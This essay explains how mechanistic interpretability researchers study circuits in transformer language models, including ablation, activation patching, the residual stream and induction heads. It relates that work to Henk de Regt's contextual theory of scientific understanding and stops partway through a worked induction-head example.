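# Conceptual toolkits that make neural circuits intelligible to specialists

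## What are neural circuits, and who studies them?

In artificial intelligence research, a circuit is a set of connected components inside a trained neural network that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as working out which state a city is in. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for circuits to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal interactions. They mainly study transformers, the type of network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose a transformer's layout and training procedure, but they don't design its circuits, which form during training. As a result, they can build a working system without knowing in any detail how it works.

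### One sentence passing through a language model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. Its opening example is the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin".

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The cuts do not always fall where a reader would put them. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model that researchers often study, uses four tokens for "Colosseum". The program then turns each token into a long list of numbers, and every later step is arithmetic.

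That arithmetic uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights, which many writers call parameters, are set during training. They describe the connections inside the network and stay the same for every input sentence. A large model has billions or even trillions of them. Training starts with random weights, and an algorithm adjusts them slightly after each attempt to predict the next word, over trillions of attempts. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular text, so replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the activations but not the weights.

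The computation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer has a part called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the numbers at each token position separately, and a part that moves information between positions. That second part consists of several attention heads working side by side. An attention head copies information from some positions in the text to others, and it does so in a fixed sequence:

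1. From the activations at every position, the head computes three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value.
2. To update the position of the last word, "is", it multiplies the query there with the key at each earlier position (and its own), entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives one score per position.
3. It divides the scores by the square root of the lists' length and turns them into shares that add up to 1, using a standard function called softmax.
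4. It adds up the values from all those positions in proportion to their shares, and delivers the result to the position of "is".

If a head gives "Dallas" a share of 0.9, nearly all of its output comes from "Dallas". Later positions never contribute because the architecture blocks them.

Every layer adds its output to a running sum at each position, called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from it. After the last layer, a final step converts the sum at the last position into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Austin" gets the highest probability. To produce the next word, the program appends "Austin" to the text and runs the model again.

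### Why the numbers alone explain little

Anyone who holds the weights can inspect all of this. Neuroscientists have no comparable data. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) compares the available data to a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, but notes that the numbers still do not amount to an explanation. Users who run the model learn what it answers, but not why it gave that answer or what would have changed it.

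Neural networks are hard to understand partly because they are so large. SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026) estimates that a model with 200 billion weights, printed in 14-point type, would cover about 46 square miles, roughly the area of San Francisco. Small networks can be baffling too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. People would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which in effect turns the numbers into angles and adds those. Researchers had every weight from the start, but they recognised the method only in retrospect because they lacked the idea of adding angles.

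Two models can give the same answers to every test question while one relies on a sound general method and the other on a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar cases, so behaviour alone does not show how a model works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, gives this as its main argument for looking inside models.

### What a circuit explanation offers instead

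Barez and colleagues represent a model's whole computation as a diagram, with its components as nodes and the flow of information between them as arrows. They define a circuit as the part of this diagram whose nodes and arrows jointly produce some behaviour. Some researchers look for the smallest set of attention heads and MLPs that reproduces an ability across a set of test questions. Others trace how the model produced its answer to a single prompt.

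Lindsey and colleagues did the latter for the Dallas sentence. In their diagram, components that represent Dallas strengthen components that represent Texas, which combine with components for the idea of a capital to raise the probability of "Austin". The diagram also includes a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that skips the Texas step. This explanation replaces billions of multiplications with a few named steps, and it is specific enough that it could be wrong, for example if Claude had memorised the sentence and did not use the Texas step at all.

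Getting this far took a good deal of human judgement. Lindsey and colleagues first trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million units, called "features", that often match a recognisable concept. They computed which features influenced which for this one prompt and cut the weaker links. Then they read examples of text that activated each feature, and labelled and grouped the features by hand. The result describes the substitute. That it also holds for Claude is a hypothesis, and testing it requires interfering with Claude itself.

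### Ablation and activation patching

In ablation, researchers remove a component's output and measure the effect. The simplest way is to set the component's activations to zero, or to their average over many texts, and run the model again. If the Dallas components contribute to the answer, removing them should make "Austin" less likely. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger intervention, pushing the activations below zero, and their results roughly matched the diagram. The model named other state capitals when they suppressed the Dallas group, and gave completions that were not capitals when they suppressed the group that promotes naming a capital. Suppressing Dallas also weakened the Texas group but left the "say a capital" group largely unchanged, which would be unlikely if the intervention had simply damaged the whole model.

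Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model first completes a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris", and then a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". In a third run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activations at one layer and one position with those recorded during the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the substituted activations carried the information that separates the two cases. If nothing changes, the information was somewhere else. Researchers normally repeat this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

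They usually report the result as a fraction:

(patched score − target score) / (source score − target score)

The score could be the probability of "Paris". Suppose it is 0.02 on the Colosseum prompt, 0.92 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and 0.74 after patching. The fraction is then (0.74 − 0.02) / (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.8, so the patch recovered 80% of the difference. Barez and colleagues warn that the measure becomes unreliable when the two prompts have nearly the same score before patching, because the denominator is then close to zero.

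Lindsey and colleagues used the same idea in the Dallas study. They suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step exists, because the swap probably wouldn't have produced that answer if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

Neither test is foolproof. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have switched off one part of a network only to see other parts change and take over its function, so a component that seems unimportant when ablated may matter a great deal when the network runs normally. Even when there is strong evidence that a fact is stored in one place, editing another place can still change it. The explanations that pass these tests are also partial. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80%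 of the variation in the behaviour it describes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their diagrams on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes.

### Who does this work

The people who study neural circuits work in more places than the example from Anthropic suggests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 29 authors, of whom five listed Anthropic or Google DeepMind as their affiliation and nine listed a university. The other fifteen worked at smaller organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, the open-source research group EleutherAI and the startup Goodfire. Apollo put the review together and supplied six of the authors, so the count overstates Apollo's share of the field. Governments also employ some specialists; the UK's AI Security Institute had a team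 working on model internals by 2025. Fellowships bring in people from outside the companies. The new technique in Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), published in *Circuits Updates*, comes from a project that Kola Ayonrinde led through Anthropic's fellows programme.

The field remains small. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno cite attendance of just over 600 at a December 2025 workshop as a mark of success. People also move between employers, and whole organisations may change hands or form partnerships. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Because affiliations can change, "insider" here means anyone with the working skills of this community, regardless of employer.

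Researchers in the field disagree about its purpose. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse engineering to work on problems more directly relevant to safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully decomposing models towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of why a model misbehaved.

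They also disagree widely about how much they understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 Goodfire essay, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, according to *Media Monitor*'s 2026 summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Part of the gap must come from different ideas of what counts as understanding, since labelling a neuron is a much smaller achievement than explaining what a network does with it. An outsider can't easily tell how large that part is.

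### Explanations for specialists and explanations for users

Most people who want an AI system explained want something other than a description of its circuits. For example, someone whose loan application was rejected by a model wants to know which entry counted against them. Input attribution methods address that kind of question by scoring each word, pixel or entry for its influence on the output. They do not describe the computation between input and output. Lincroft and colleagues also cite research in which some heat maps of these scores looked much the same whether or not the model had learned anything.

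Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish research that explains opaque models to various groups of non-specialists from research that explains them to theorists, who form hypotheses, test them and refine their theories over many rounds. They place mechanistic interpretability in the second group. Its publications support this classification. Ayonrinde and Lindsey address researchers already active in the area and ask them to treat the results as they would a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Users of the standard software need to know how to program neural networks. Lindsey and colleagues say that even the interactive diagrams accompanying the Dallas study take time to master, so they published simplified drawings beside them.

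Circuits also matter to people who don't study them. Developers have begun using interpretability to judge whether their models are safe, and Lindsey lists intelligible public communication about the causes of misbehaviour among the reasons for his team's new direction. Other people will have to decide whether to believe such accounts, and some will do so as part of an external audit, which is an assessment of a model or its developer by people independent of that developer. Depending on their access, the auditors may work from the model's answers alone or may also examine its weights and activations.

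Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal with it. Someone must have this ability, and the philosopher Henk de Regt bases his general theory of scientific understanding on the skills of the people who understand. If circuit explanations make sense only to people trained in a special vocabulary, what does everyone else gain from them, and who can check them?

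## What makes a theory intelligible, according to de Regt?

Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science at Radboud University, holds that scientists understand a phenomenon only when they can explain it with a theory they are able to use. Whether they can use it depends partly on the theory and partly on their own skills, so a theory may be intelligible to one group of scientists but not to another. He and Dennis Dieks set out this contextual theory of understanding in a 2005 paper. De Regt developed it in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) and defended it again in *Understanding in science and beyond* (2025), a chapter in a volume on understanding and conscious experience.

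### Why understanding needs a subject

For decades most philosophers of science ignored understanding and studied explanation instead. In Carl Hempel's account, which dominated the field, an explanation is a valid argument that derives an event from at least one universal law and a description of the circumstances. For example, metals expand when they get hot; this rail is metal and the sun heated it; so it expanded. This argument is valid no matter who reads it, but whether it makes anything clearer depends on the reader. Hempel therefore treated understanding as a psychological by-product of explanation that philosophers could leave to psychologists. According to *From Explanation to Understanding* (de Regt, 2019), he wanted norms that separate good explanations from bad ones, and facts about how particular people respond to an explanation could not supply them.

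Hempel did accept one sense of "understanding", in which an explanation gives understanding in so far as it shows that the event was to be expected. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner point out in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* that it is unclear whether this understanding lies in the logical relation itself or in somebody's ability to show it, and they choose the ability. An explanation relates a theory to a phenomenon, and one can say that a theory explains the tides without mentioning any person. Understanding also requires a subject, who uses the explanation to understand the phenomenon.

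Hempel worried that anything involving a subject must also be subjective. Michael Scriven had already answered in 1962 that examiners test understanding every day, just as they test knowledge. De Regt agrees that understanding is more than a feeling. He thinks the "aha" experience has no epistemic function, meaning that it is no evidence that the person who has it is right. Other contributors to the volume that de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner edited disagree about this. Peter Lipton thinks the feeling can guide scientists towards good explanations, and Stephen Grimm thinks it is about as reliable as the background beliefs of whoever has it. Petri Ylikoski thinks it does damage, because people overestimate how deeply they understand.

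De Regt and Dieks also had a reason, drawn from the way scientists work, for bringing the subject in. Almost nothing about any particular object follows from Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. To apply it to a pendulum, a physicist has to build a model, which means treating the weight as a point, ignoring the mass of the string and the drag of the air, and assuming that the swings are small. Only then does the law give the time of one full swing:

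T = 2π√(L/g)

Here L is the length of the string and g the strength of gravity. The physicist can't learn from the second law which of those simplifications are harmless. Ducheyne's *Understanding (in) Newton's Argument for Universal Gravitation* explains De Regt and Dieks's conclusion that scientists need the skill to apply a theory as well as the theory itself. They acquire that skill within a scientific community, whose members also judge whether they have it.

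### Intelligibility, CIT and CUP

De Regt's theory rests on a definition and two criteria. Lawler quotes all three in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, a review of de Regt's 2017 book.

De Regt defines intelligibility as "the value that scientists attribute to the cluster of qualities ..." that make it easier for them to use. Using a theory mainly means building explanatory models with it. The qualities can belong to the theory "in one or more of its representations", so physicists may find a theory intelligible as a set of pictures but not as a set of equations. Because the qualities form a cluster, no single one has to be present. The three most important, according to de Regt, are that scientists can visualise the theory, that it appeals to causes, and that it unifies different phenomena. Others include simplicity and continuity.

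De Regt's criterion for intelligible theories (CIT) gives one way to recognise that a theory is intelligible. A theory T is intelligible to a group of scientists working in a context C if they "can recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact ...".

The criterion for understanding phenomena, or CUP, links intelligible theories to the world. Scientists understand a phenomenon P if and only if there is an explanation of P that meets three conditions:

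1. It is "based on an intelligible theory T".
2. It is empirically adequate, which is to say that it fits the evidence.
3. It is internally consistent.

The two criteria differ in logical strength. CUP contains the phrase "if and only if", so each of its conditions is necessary and the three together are sufficient. CIT contains only "if", so a theory is intelligible to scientists who can foresee its consequences without calculating, but those who can't may still find it intelligible in some other way. De Regt calls the criterion CIT₁ in his book, which leaves room for a CIT₂, though he doesn't offer one. Lawler notices that de Regt sometimes writes as if CIT were a test of whether a theory is intelligible, although by his own definition failing it doesn't show that a theory is unintelligible.

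De Regt also limits his theory to understanding why something happens, as opposed to knowing how to do something or grasping a whole subject. He built it on the history of physics and concedes that it may not apply to economics and the social sciences.

### Heating a gas in a closed vessel

The standard example comes from the kinetic theory of gases, which describes a gas as many molecules moving and colliding with each other and with the walls of their container. What happens to the pressure when someone heats a gas in a sealed, rigid vessel?

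Heating a gas raises the average energy of its molecules, so they move faster. They therefore hit the walls more often and harder. Pressure is the combined effect of these impacts, so it rises. A physicist can reason through this in a few seconds without writing anything down. The same picture explains why the pressure also rises when someone squeezes the gas into half the space at a constant temperature. The molecules travel a shorter distance between impacts, so they hit the walls more often.

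All of this is qualitative. It gives the direction of the change and leaves out the size. For the size one has to calculate, and the calculation follows the steps of the story. A molecule of mass m that hits a wall head-on at speed v and bounces straight back gives the wall a momentum of 2mv, which is the "harder" part. The number of such hits per second is also proportional to v, which is the "more often" part. Speed therefore counts twice, and the pressure grows with v², as the energy of motion does. Adding up over all molecules and directions gives

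P = (2/3) × N⟨E⟩/V

where P is the pressure, N the number of molecules, ⟨E⟩ their average energy of motion and V the volume. That average energy is proportional to the absolute temperature. Warming the vessel from 300 to 330 kelvin, or roughly from 27 to 57 degrees Celsius, therefore raises the pressure by 10%.

De Regt and Dieks put the qualitative step first for this reason. In a passage that Ducheyne quotes, they write that qualitative reasoning gives us understanding "before we embark on detailed calculations" and then guides those calculations. For example, a physicist who already knows that speed matters in two ways knows what to look for in the algebra.

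A student who has only memorised "hotter gas, higher pressure" also gives the right answer in this example, just as quickly and with no calculation. Lawler objects that CIT commits de Regt to saying that someone who cites a mere correlation can understand, and de Regt accepts something close to this. Changing the question would often distinguish the student from the physicist. If the vessel has a lid that slides freely, the heated gas pushes the lid up until the pressure inside again matches the pressure outside, so the pressure ends where it began. The physicist can see this by picturing molecules striking the lid, while the student's rule gives the wrong answer. CIT refers to "consequences" in the plural but doesn't specify how many a person has to recognise or how varied they must be.

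### Conceptual tools and the skills to use them

De Regt and Dieks wrote in 2005 that recognising a theory's consequences intuitively "requires conceptual tools", and compared this recognition with the rules of thumb that people use to solve problems. The picture of colliding molecules is one such tool. Poliseli, in *The emergence of scientific understanding in current ecological research practice*, identifies visualisation, causal reasoning and unification among the tools in de Regt's later account. A community's conceptual toolkit consists of all the concepts, diagrams and practised ways of reasoning that let its members use a theory.

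De Regt claims that a theory becomes intelligible when its qualities match the skills of the scientists who use it. For example, a theory that is easy to visualize suits people who think well in pictures, while an abstract algebraic theory may suit mathematicians better. When the match is good, scientists can reason with the theory intuitively. De Regt takes his idea of intuition from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, for whom an intuition is a judgement that comes to mind at once, without full awareness of what produced it. Intuition comes from long learning in a particular setting, so nobody can write it out in full as a set of rules.

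Sabina Leonelli, whose work on biologists Poliseli draws on, divides these skills into theoretical ones, such as handling models and concepts; performative ones, such as handling instruments and specimens; and social ones, such as presenting work in the form colleagues expect. Each field has its own terminology, representations and methods, which de Regt and colleagues say usually take years of training to use. They add that someone unfamiliar with the setting can neither use these tools to understand phenomena nor communicate that understanding to the specialists. They therefore call scientific understanding a social achievement rather than an individual one.

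### Kelvin's models and the quarrel over quantum mechanics

If intelligibility depends on skills and tools, it should change when the tools do. De Regt argues from history that it has.

The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin thought the test of whether we understand a subject in physics is "Can we make a mechanical model of it?" Many of his contemporaries shared this approach. A mechanical model let physicists apply what they knew about familiar moving parts to things they couldn't see. In the twentieth century, quantum theory showed that mechanical models don't work everywhere, and physicists had to argue about what else could count as understanding.

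Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics, developed in the mid-1920s, was an abstract mathematical theory of the atom that offered no picture of what happens inside it. Erwin Schrödinger complained that it lacked *Anschaulichkeit*, a German word that means both "visualisability" and "intelligibility". He argued that we cannot change our habit of thinking in space and time, and that "what we cannot comprehend within it we cannot understand at all". Heisenberg replied in effect that a theory nobody can visualise may still provide understanding. According to de Regt and colleagues, physicists in Heisenberg's circle in Copenhagen and Göttingen believed in 1926 that matrix mechanics made atomic phenomena understandable, but most other physicists did not.

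De Regt takes neither man's side completely, arguing in *Visualization as a tool for understanding* (2014) that visualisation is an effective tool for understanding but not a necessary condition for it. On this view, Schrödinger was right that pictures help but wrong to think that nobody could understand without them. Causal reasoning and unification have the same status for de Regt. Philosophers had argued for years over whether explanations give understanding because they reveal causes or because they bring many phenomena under few principles. De Regt can say that each works for scientists with the right skills and that neither is necessary.

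### Individuals, communities and science as a whole

De Regt separates three levels so that his flexible theory doesn't let everyone decide for themselves what counts as understanding. At the macro level, that of science as a whole, all scientists share the aim of understanding phenomena. At the meso level, scientific communities differ over which qualities make a theory usable, as the physicists of 1926 did. The micro level is the individual scientist, with a particular training and particular talents. The definition of intelligibility is meant for science in general, and CIT describes what intelligibility consists of in communities like those of the physicists he studied. He says little about individuals, although they are the ones who have the skills.

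Lawler objects that CUP mentions no subject, although understanding is supposed to need one. Read literally, CUP is satisfied as soon as a suitable explanation exists, even if nobody has read it. De Regt does say elsewhere that the explanation must be accessible to those who understand, but he doesn't say whether one person is enough, or a small group of pioneers, or whether it must be most of the field. In the case of matrix mechanics, the answer determines whether "physics" understood the atom in 1926 or only the circle around Heisenberg did. The simplest repair is to say each time whose understanding is in question. That fits the spirit of a contextual theory, but it means that a sentence such as "science understands P" is incomplete unless it names the community.

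Lawler also objects to CIT. Foreseeing a theory's consequences seems to her to be a sign that scientists find it intelligible, not a condition that makes it so, just as conversing fluently is a sign that someone knows Italian. De Regt could accept this reading with little change to his account, and he would no longer have to claim that citing a correlation can provide understanding. The student with the memorised rule would then show a misleading sign of intelligibility.

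### Huygens reads Newton

Christiaan Huygens, the Dutch mathematician and physicist, was among the ablest readers of Newton's *Principia* (1687), but he found absurd its central idea that two bodies attract each other across empty space. To him, an intelligible cause of gravity could involve only matter, with its sizes, shapes and motions, and bodies had to push each other by contact. He explained gravity by a fluid of tiny particles rushing around the earth in all directions. These particles tend to fly outwards, and they push any body that doesn't keep up with them towards the centre.

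Huygens could still work with Newton's theory. Ducheyne's best evidence is a test Huygens devised to decide between his own theory and Newton's. In 1672–73 the astronomer Jean Richer had found that a pendulum beating seconds had to be shorter in Cayenne, near the equator, than in Paris. By the pendulum formula, this means that gravity is weaker in Cayenne. Huygens attributed the whole difference to the earth's rotation, which partly offsets gravity at the equator. Newton's theory adds a second effect. The rotating earth bulges at the equator, which changes the combined pull of its parts on a body at the surface. Newton's theory therefore predicts a larger variation, and measurements in the eighteenth century decided the matter in its favour.

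Ducheyne concludes that de Regt and Dieks ask for too much in their 2005 claim that understanding requires the right combination of skills and of theoretical qualities that make the theory intelligible. Huygens had the skills but rejected the most important quality, and he still understood the theory in both outline and detail. In a private exchange in 2007, Ducheyne reports, de Regt replied that CIT covers only the first step in understanding a theory.

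The reply doesn't quite work here, since Huygens took the later steps too. The wording of CIT helps de Regt more. Huygens could see that Newton's theory implies a larger variation than his own, which is the sort of qualitative consequence CIT refers to. By that criterion Newton's theory was intelligible to him, whatever he called it. The problem is the definition of intelligibility as a value that scientists attribute to a theory, which doesn't distinguish being able to use a theory from approving of its concepts. Huygens could use Newton's theory but didn't approve of its concepts. De Regt could say that Huygens valued the qualities that made the theory usable, such as its mathematical order, while rejecting it as an account of causes. On that reading, "intelligible" means something close to "usable by these people", and people can learn to use concepts they don't believe in.

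### Just-so stories and the length of shadows

The philosopher of science Kareem Khalifa doubts that the three conditions in CUP are enough. A just-so story, such as Kipling's tale that the elephant got its trunk when a crocodile pulled its nose, is easy to follow, consistent, and fits the fact it was invented to explain, but it gives no understanding of elephants. Khalifa thinks de Regt makes the problem worse by treating empirical adequacy and consistency as values that scientists may rank and apply differently from case to case. Every explanation must have both to some degree, but nobody knows how much of each is required.

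Khalifa also complains that it is vague to require an explanation to be "based on" a theory, which is the obvious way to rule out just-so stories. De Regt doesn't require scientists to deduce the explanation from the theory, and Lawler, who reports and shares the complaint, notes that the theory may merely constrain the explanation. De Regt is also generous about what counts as a theory. He excludes intelligent design, the view that living things owe their form to a designer, because its principles don't help anyone construct specific explanations that fit the evidence. He includes psychology and sociology, although he says they rely on "loosely circumscribed theoretical principles". Khalifa isn't convinced that these fields clearly fare better than intelligent design.

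De Regt's reason for excluding intelligent design suggests a workable rule. To count as a theory, something should help its users explain cases that nobody had in mind when it was written. Someone who has the kinetic picture can extend an explanation of the sealed vessel to the sliding lid, but the crocodile story doesn't help anyone explain the giraffe's neck. The rule is stricter than the text of CUP, and theories can meet it to different degrees, but it would exclude most just-so stories.

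Given the angle of the sun, we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. Most philosophers say that the pole explains the shadow but the shadow doesn't explain the pole, because the causation runs one way. De Regt answers that in some contexts the shadow does explain the height. Khalifa thinks de Regt gives up this asymmetry unnecessarily, because nothing in CUP requires him to count every derivation as an explanation. De Regt could have adopted whatever account of explanation suits the subject, and used intelligibility only to decide which explanations give understanding.

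### Counterfeit understanding

A group of scientists can reason fluently with a false theory. J. D. Trout warned in 2002 that the sense of understanding is a poor guide to good explanation. De Regt replied in 2004 that, on this view, understanding is "irrelevant, if not dangerous", and explanations need only accurate theories. *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (Trout, 2005) objects that de Regt missed the distinction the argument depended on, between genuine and counterfeit understanding. Trout is a realist and offers an account of genuine understanding in scientific explanation. He thinks de Regt's emphasis on skills and intelligible theories obscures what explanation is.

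De Regt and Trout are closer on feelings than their exchange suggests, since de Regt also gives the feeling of understanding no weight as evidence. Their main disagreement is about truth. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) argues that understanding a phenomenon is the ability to use a theory to predict how the system will behave, and that the crucial condition is that the theory be intelligible, not that it be true. He has a good reason, since scientists constantly reason with models they know to be false, such as a pendulum with a weightless string, and it would be odd to say that none of them understand pendulums. He also wrote a chapter with Victor Gijsbers called *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*, which uses Trout's word "genuine".

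In de Regt's account, only evidence can distinguish real understanding from counterfeit. A theory is intelligible to a community that uses it fluently, but by CUP the community understands the phenomenon only if the theory's predictions succeed. It then counts as understanding the phenomenon even if later generations reject the theory. CUP can therefore expose counterfeit understanding only where someone has checked the predictions, and fluency doesn't show that anyone has. De Regt maintains that his theory of understanding is still normative, and in 2019 he used the chemical revolution of the late eighteenth century to argue that it can assess what scientists do as well as describe it.

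### Four years with an ecologist

All of these cases come from history, where the outcome is known and false starts are often missing from the record. Luana Poliseli applied de Regt's theory to research in progress. Over four years and more than 45 meetings, she followed an ecologist who wanted to explain how communities of native bees organise themselves on farmland in the Chapada Diamantina, in north-eastern Brazil, and what this means for pollination.

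Much of what she saw agrees with de Regt. The ecologist drew more than 21 sketches and diagrams and threw many of them away. Trying to draw the mechanism showed him gaps in his own knowledge and in the published literature, so even the failed drawings helped him. He reasoned about causes, for instance by asking which bee traits would change the amount of pollen reaching a flower if they were absent. He combined ideas from three bodies of theory. He also met CIT, because he used the theory to work out scenarios without exact calculation. In one scenario, farming has only just arrived, the patches of vegetation are well connected, and pollinators find plenty of food. In another, farmland dominates and small bees survive only in the remaining patches, so large bees carry much of the pollen between patches.

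Poliseli found three things that the theory leaves out. The first is time. The ecologist's understanding came in stages, and he redefined the phenomenon itself as he went, from the diversity of pollinating insects on farmland to the make-up of native bee communities there and finally to how those communities sustain pollination. De Regt says that understanding comes in degrees, but neither CUP, which is either met or not, nor his definition of intelligibility allows for them, as Lawler also complains. The second is imagination. The ecologist ran scenarios in his head before he drew them, and de Regt says little about how anyone does this. The third is selection. Progress often meant deciding what to ignore, so the ecologist's understanding did not simply grow with the amount he knew.

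The study supports de Regt less strongly than it may appear to. In the first year, Poliseli and the ecologist together wrote the working guidelines for his project, which included an instruction to sketch mechanisms, so it is not surprising that sketches turned out to matter. Much of the evidence is his own account of how his thinking developed, and Poliseli herself calls any generalisation from a single case hypothetical. She also followed one person, whereas de Regt's theory is mainly about communities. Her objection about time still holds, because a single researcher who comes to understand something gradually is enough to show that a yes-or-no criterion is incomplete.

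## How do the residual stream and induction heads let specialists predict without calculating?

A physicist who pictures colliding molecules can tell whether the pressure will rise or fall without calculating. Specialists in neural circuits reason similarly with the residual stream and the induction head, so these concepts are a good place to look for the foresight that de Regt's CIT describes. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced both in a study of toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then gave induction heads a definition that also works for larger models, and reported their formation in 34 transformers during training.

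Elhage and colleagues, who do not claim to offer new mathematics, rewrote the transformer's calculations in an equivalent form that would be very slow to run on a computer but is easier for people to reason about. De Regt's definition of intelligibility allows for this, since a theory may be usable in one representation and not in another.

### The residual stream as a running sum

The running sum at each token position is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer updates it in the same way:

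new state = old state + sum of the attention heads' outputs + MLP output

In each layer, the MLP reads the stream after the heads have added their outputs. After the last layer, the stream contains the token's starting numbers plus everything that every head and MLP has added.

To score "Austin", the model multiplies this final list, entry by entry, by a fixed list of weights for "Austin" and adds up the products. Multiplying a sum gives the same result as multiplying its parts and then adding them, so the score splits into one contribution per component. For example, a stream of only two numbers might start at (1, 0) from the token. If a head adds (2, 1) and an MLP adds (−1, 3), the stream ends at (2, 4). With weights of (1, 0.5) for "Austin", the score is 2 + 2 = 4. The starting numbers contribute 1 of this, the head 2.5 and the MLP 0.5. Researchers call this method direct logit attribution.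 A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

A head can contribute nothing directly to the output and still be essential, because later components may use what it wrote. Every component reads the residual stream by multiplying it by its input weights, and writes to it through its output weights. Because the stream is a sum, multiplying one component's output weights by a later component's input weights shows how strongly the later one picks up what the earlier one wrote, even with twenty layers in between. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting products virtual weights. If they are close to zero, the later component picks up almost nothing from the earlier one.

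A single head typically works with only 64 or 128 numbers, so two heads can write to separate parts of a large stream without interfering. What a head writes stays there unless another component removes it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. A specialist who learns that a head in layer 3 writes some information can therefore expect to find it in layer 20, and can look for a component that removed it if it isn't there. But many signals must overlap, because halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

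*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for locating and editing facts in transformers, reports that the field has converged on this reading of the architecture. The Bau Lab at Northeastern University teaches it in course notes as part of a "unified mental map" that students can use to think through other papers.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

An attention head's queries, keys and values are only intermediate steps. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the weights together and were left with two matrices per head. One determines where the head looks:

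score(i, j) = xᵢ · (W_QK xⱼ) / √d

Here xᵢ is the stream at the position that receives information, xⱼ the stream at a position it might come from, and d the length of the queries and keys. W_QK combines the query and key weights. Softmax turns the scores into shares, and the other matrix, W_OV, which combines the value and output weights, determines what the head moves:

output(i) = Σⱼ share(i, j) × W_OV xⱼ

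An attention head's query-key (QK) circuit sets the share of attention each position gives to each token, and its output-value (OV) circuit determines what that token adds to the position. Specialists can study each circuit on its own, for example by recording a head's attention shares in one run and holding them fixed in the next. With the shares fixed, a token that receives the same share of attention from two positions adds exactly the same thing to both.

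This separation lets specialists predict an odd kind of mistake. In a one-layer, attention-only model, a head links three tokens: an earlier one, the current one and a possible next one. Suppose one head helps produce both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit must make both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit must raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay" when the head attends to "keep". But the OV circuit's effect doesn't depend on the current token, so the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

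Knowing the principle does not make the whole model easy to grasp. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV circuit written out token by token has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of one-layer models to that of someone who knows what it means to query a large database. They fully understand the algorithm, but nobody can hold the contents in their head. An induction head is easier to think about because one rule covers every token.

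### Building an induction head

In the sequence K R M T K, where each letter is a token, R followed the first K, so R is a reasonable guess for the next token. A single attention head can't easily make this guess. Its QK circuit could match the final K with the first K, but its OV circuit would then move information about K. To copy R, the head would have to attend to R's position, where nothing shows that K came before it.

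Two heads in different layers solve the problem:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head looks one position back from every token and writes what it finds into a separate part of the stream. The position of R now also carries the mark "after K".
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, K, and its keys from the marks. The two match only at R.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies R to the final position and raises the score of R as the next token.

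Suppose R, the match, scores 4 and the other four each score 0. Softmax raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, R's share is 54.6 / (54.6 + 4), or about 0.93.

| Position | Token | Mark | Score | Share | Share without the marks |
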